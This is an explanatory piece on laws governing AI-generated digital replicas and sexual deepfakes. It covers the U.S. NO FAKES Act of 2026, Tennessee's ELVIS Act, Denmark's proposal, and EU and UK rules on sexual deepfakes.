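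The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a replica as "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular person, which excludes most cartoons. Labelling a replica "AI-generated" would not be a defence. The bill exempts news, satire and biography unless the replica is sexually explicit. A living adult could license their likeness for up to ten years by signing a document that describes the uses in reasonably specific terms. Such a licence is much closer to useful consent than a liveness check is. Union agreements on digital replicas could set different terms.

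Under a safe harbour for generators, a company would be liable for offering a tool only if the tool is designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A website selling an add-on model of one actress might be liable, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini almost certainly wouldn't be, however many replicas their users made. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is similarly limited to tools whose primary purpose is to reproduce people's likenesses or voices without permission, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining right of publicity*.

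Online services would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies with the same digital fingerprint. The bill defines this fingerprint so narrowly that it would match only copies of the same work, not other pictures of the same face. The version introduced in May stated that, apart from these removals, services had no duty to monitor for replicas.

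Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms. The worry is partly justified, because a site that ignores its duties could owe up to $750,000 for one work, while a site that removes a legitimate parody risks little. As Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* points out, the 2026 version, unlike earlier drafts, lets people contest the removal of material they posted. But they would have to give their contact details and a notarised signature and wait at least 14 days, which might well lead an anonymous satirist to give up. False notices would carry a penalty of at least $25,000, which should discourage the most blatant abuse.

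The bill would also give the dead a limited right lasting ten years. The estate could renew it for as long as it keeps using the likeness, up to 70 years after death. For Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, the right could last until 2038. His estate would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right through copyright law in 2025. People could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their appearance or voice, except in satire and parody. As with NO FAKES, the person would have to find the picture first.

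The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise creating sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and then publishing them, where serious harm is likely. Britain had already made sharing such images a crime, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also criminalises creating them or asking someone else to. A user there who has a generator undress a colleague can therefore commit a crime even if nobody else sees the result. This may deter some people, but it makes the user responsible and doesn't specify which checks the company should run.

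A rule about the tools would apply directly to the company. After the Grok scandal, the European Parliament and the EU's member states backed adding to the AI Act a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A provider could largely comply without a face gallery by refusing to make sexual edits to any image of a realistic person.
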